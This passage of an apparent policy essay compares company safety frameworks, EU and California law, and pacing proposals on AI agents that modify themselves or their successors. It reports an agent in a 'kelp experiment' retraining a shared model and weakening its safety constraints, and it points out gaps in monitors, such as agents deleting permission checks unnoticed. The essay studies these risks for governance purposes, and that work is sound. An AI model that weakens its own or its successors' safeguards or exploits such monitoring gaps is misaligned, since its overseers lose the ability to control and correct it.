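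The same policy describes the problem more clearly than the other two documents. A separate threshold covers models used so widely inside AI companies that they could manipulate how their successors are trained and released, or the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It applies whether the sabotage is deliberate or inadvertent. Anthropic recommends restricting such models' access, reviewing code and monitoring their behaviour. At this threshold, the company itself commits to describing in its reports its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

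Google DeepMind comes closest to regulating access directly. For models above its research thresholds, it recommends security measures against unauthorised changes to the weights, including measures that stop anyone from gaining access alone. It also lists limiting what a model is able to do as a possible safeguard. But it doesn't say which changes an agent may make with authorisation, and the agent in the kelp experiment had been given all the access it used.

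The framework has a gap for retrained models too. Before releasing a later version of a model, Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and only if this could undermine the case for accepting the risk. A version that no longer refuses some requests but is no more capable does not meet the first condition. Monitoring after release might still detect the change.

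### Internal use, and who decides

An agent can weaken its successor's safety constraints long before either is released to the public, so a policy that applies only at release comes too late. All three companies now cover some internal use. Google DeepMind requires an approved risk assessment before high-risk internal uses, such as automated AI research, but not before further development of the model.

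Anthropic's policy relies on disclosure. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Its regular risk reports must also cover any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic may already be using the model while its staff write the analysis.

At the time of the July break-in, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. The company has since extended its controls. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false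 alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November, the monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

This restrains agents directly, whatever their general ability. But the investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and an agent that retrains a shared model to repair an application may do none of these.

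Company executives make the final decision in most cases. Anthropic gives outsiders and its board somewhat more say than the others do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve if the company justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is a single paragraph that names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the updated framework, calls that section thin and finds limited external accountability.

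The companies can also rewrite these policies. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026. Its board has to approve each change, and the company publishes the differences, so outsiders can at least see when a rule gets weaker. But the company can still change a rule it no longer wants to follow, just as an agent can change a setting in a file it is able to edit.

### The limit on Claude Fable 5

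In 2026 Anthropic limited how much its product Claude Fable 5 helps with some AI development work. The company estimated that the limit affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. This means little inconvenience for most users, but the figure is less useful for judging the effect on AI research, since only a small share of users do that kind of work.

Critics objected that users couldn't see when the restriction applied. An engineer who gets a poor answer may waste days looking for a mistake that isn't there. Someone measuring the model's skill at AI research may mistake the restriction for a lack of ability and underestimate what an unrestricted copy could do. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a visible limit is easier to get around, but it could still tell users that a request falls under the policy without explaining how it detects such requests.

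The restriction targets a use of the model rather than its overall capability, which makes it more precise than the company thresholds. But it concerns what the model will help people build, so an agent could comply with it and still delete a check from its own scaffold, because that takes very little AI expertise.

### Four minimum measures

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line that does address self-modification: no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, pointed out that nobody had settled what meaningful approval would involve. They proposed four measures for companies whose agents do much of their AI development:

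1. Staff should understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its models, even after agents take over the work.
2. The company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. It should quickly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated development.
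4. It should protect its critical software against theft by insiders and outsiders if rapid automated improvement becomes possible.

Companies have made the most progress on detection. OpenAI's monitoring covers much of the second measure, and Anthropic has set a similar goal.

Progress on understanding is slower. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any leading model continues reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards. Writing such a document would force staff to explain how a model was trained and why they think it is safe. The document would help much less if agents wrote it and staff only signed it.

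California and the EU legally require some disclosure to governments, while Google DeepMind says in its own policy only that it "aims" to share information about serious unmitigated risks. To prevent theft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend roughly the same high level of security once AI research is fully automated. Both also say that one company can't achieve much by adopting it alone.

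None of the four measures would remove an agent's ability to change its own limits. Detection comes closest, but it works only if someone has decided which training runs are authorised, and nobody had done that in the kelp experiment.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, and its 2025 code of practice sets out how providers of the most capable models can comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and consider whether a model can improve itself, copy itself or automate AI research.

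The code requires a company to update its safety report when it has reason to believe that a change has undermined its case for accepting a model's risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists further training and risky new integrations as reasons for an update. This is a better trigger than Google DeepMind's, since a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may need a new report even if it is no more capable than before.

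If the company makes a change deliberately, it must finish the update before offering the new version in the EU. The code is less clear about changes that an agent made and nobody at the company intended. It also doesn't specify which files an agent may edit or require a person to approve each retraining. The Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An agent can remove a refusal from a model with a tiny fraction of that computing power. A business whose maintenance agent retrained an open model this way would therefore have no duty under these rules to report the loss.

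The Act addresses learning after release more directly in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Changes to a system don't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Other changes may need a fresh assessment. This resembles Zhang and Zhang's "transition envelope", the list of changes after which a grant of authority remains valid. This rule comes closer than any other in these laws to governing self-modification, but it applies based on what a system is used for, and most coding agents aren't in the high-risk category.

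California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more fully. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks, and publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model.

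These duties cover agents that build their successors inside a company, which the EU's rules mostly don't. However, the law lets each company decide how to manage the risk, so a company's framework could allow an agent to train and deploy models without approval. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Companies must report when a model deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This requirement wouldn't cover the kelp agent, because it deceived nobody.

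OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control among its risk categories to meet both sets of rules. Guidance on agents is more practical for ordinary businesses. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), for example, advises organisations to restrict agents' access to tools and data and to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. This advice concerns what an agent is allowed to do rather than how capable it is, and a business could apply it to retraining and deployment. However, the advice is voluntary, and a business will require approval for replacing a shared model only if it recognises that doing so is high-stakes.

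### Proposals to pace development

By autumn 2026, some leaders of the top AI companies were asking for stricter rules than their own policies contained. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

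The wait is unusual among these rules because it applies to building a successor. It would only delay the damage unless people used those weeks to test the new model and its predecessor on a fixed set of harmful requests. They could then find any requests that only the predecessor refuses before the new model can affect anything that comes after it.

The rule's effect depends largely on how it defines "much stronger". If it applied to any model that scored at least 10 points above the previous one on some scale of ability, a company could make three 9-point improvements, 27 points in total, without ever having to wait. Measuring from the last model that went through a wait would prevent this. But the rule would still miss a retrained model that is less safe and no more capable.

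Part of Amodei's plan is already happening voluntarily. In November OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the plan, a company could not end such an arrangement just because the findings were inconvenient.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. The suspicion has some basis, because large companies can afford evaluators and months of testing more easily than small competitors, and Anthropic would be helping to write rules for its own market. But the wait and the power to block training would fall mainly on the leading companies, including Anthropic, and Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers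 unnecessary costs. Lawmakers could test the charge by looking at who would set the thresholds and which companies would fall below them. Even if Sacks is right about motives, the wait could still make AI development safer.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different approach at the end of November. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes it, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. To go beyond each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the threshold should be or what would count as passing.

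A shared limit would address the problem that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind raise in their policies, that a company acting alone may lose ground without making the world safer. It also needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word of a text with N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

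A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. That would be unfortunate, since the self-training systems that lost their refusals in Shao and colleagues' tests also used reinforcement learning.

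Perplexity has a more basic limitation for agents that modify themselves, because it measures only the model. If an agent deletes a permission check from its scaffold, gives itself access to a new folder or saves a harmful lesson, its model's perplexity doesn't change. Retraining changes the weights, but a model can stop refusing some requests and still predict ordinary text about as well as before. Other tests could fill some of this gap, and the check on how well people can monitor a model is a promising place to start. To cover self-modification, it would have to test whether people can detect and reverse the changes an agent makes to itself, as well as follow what it does.
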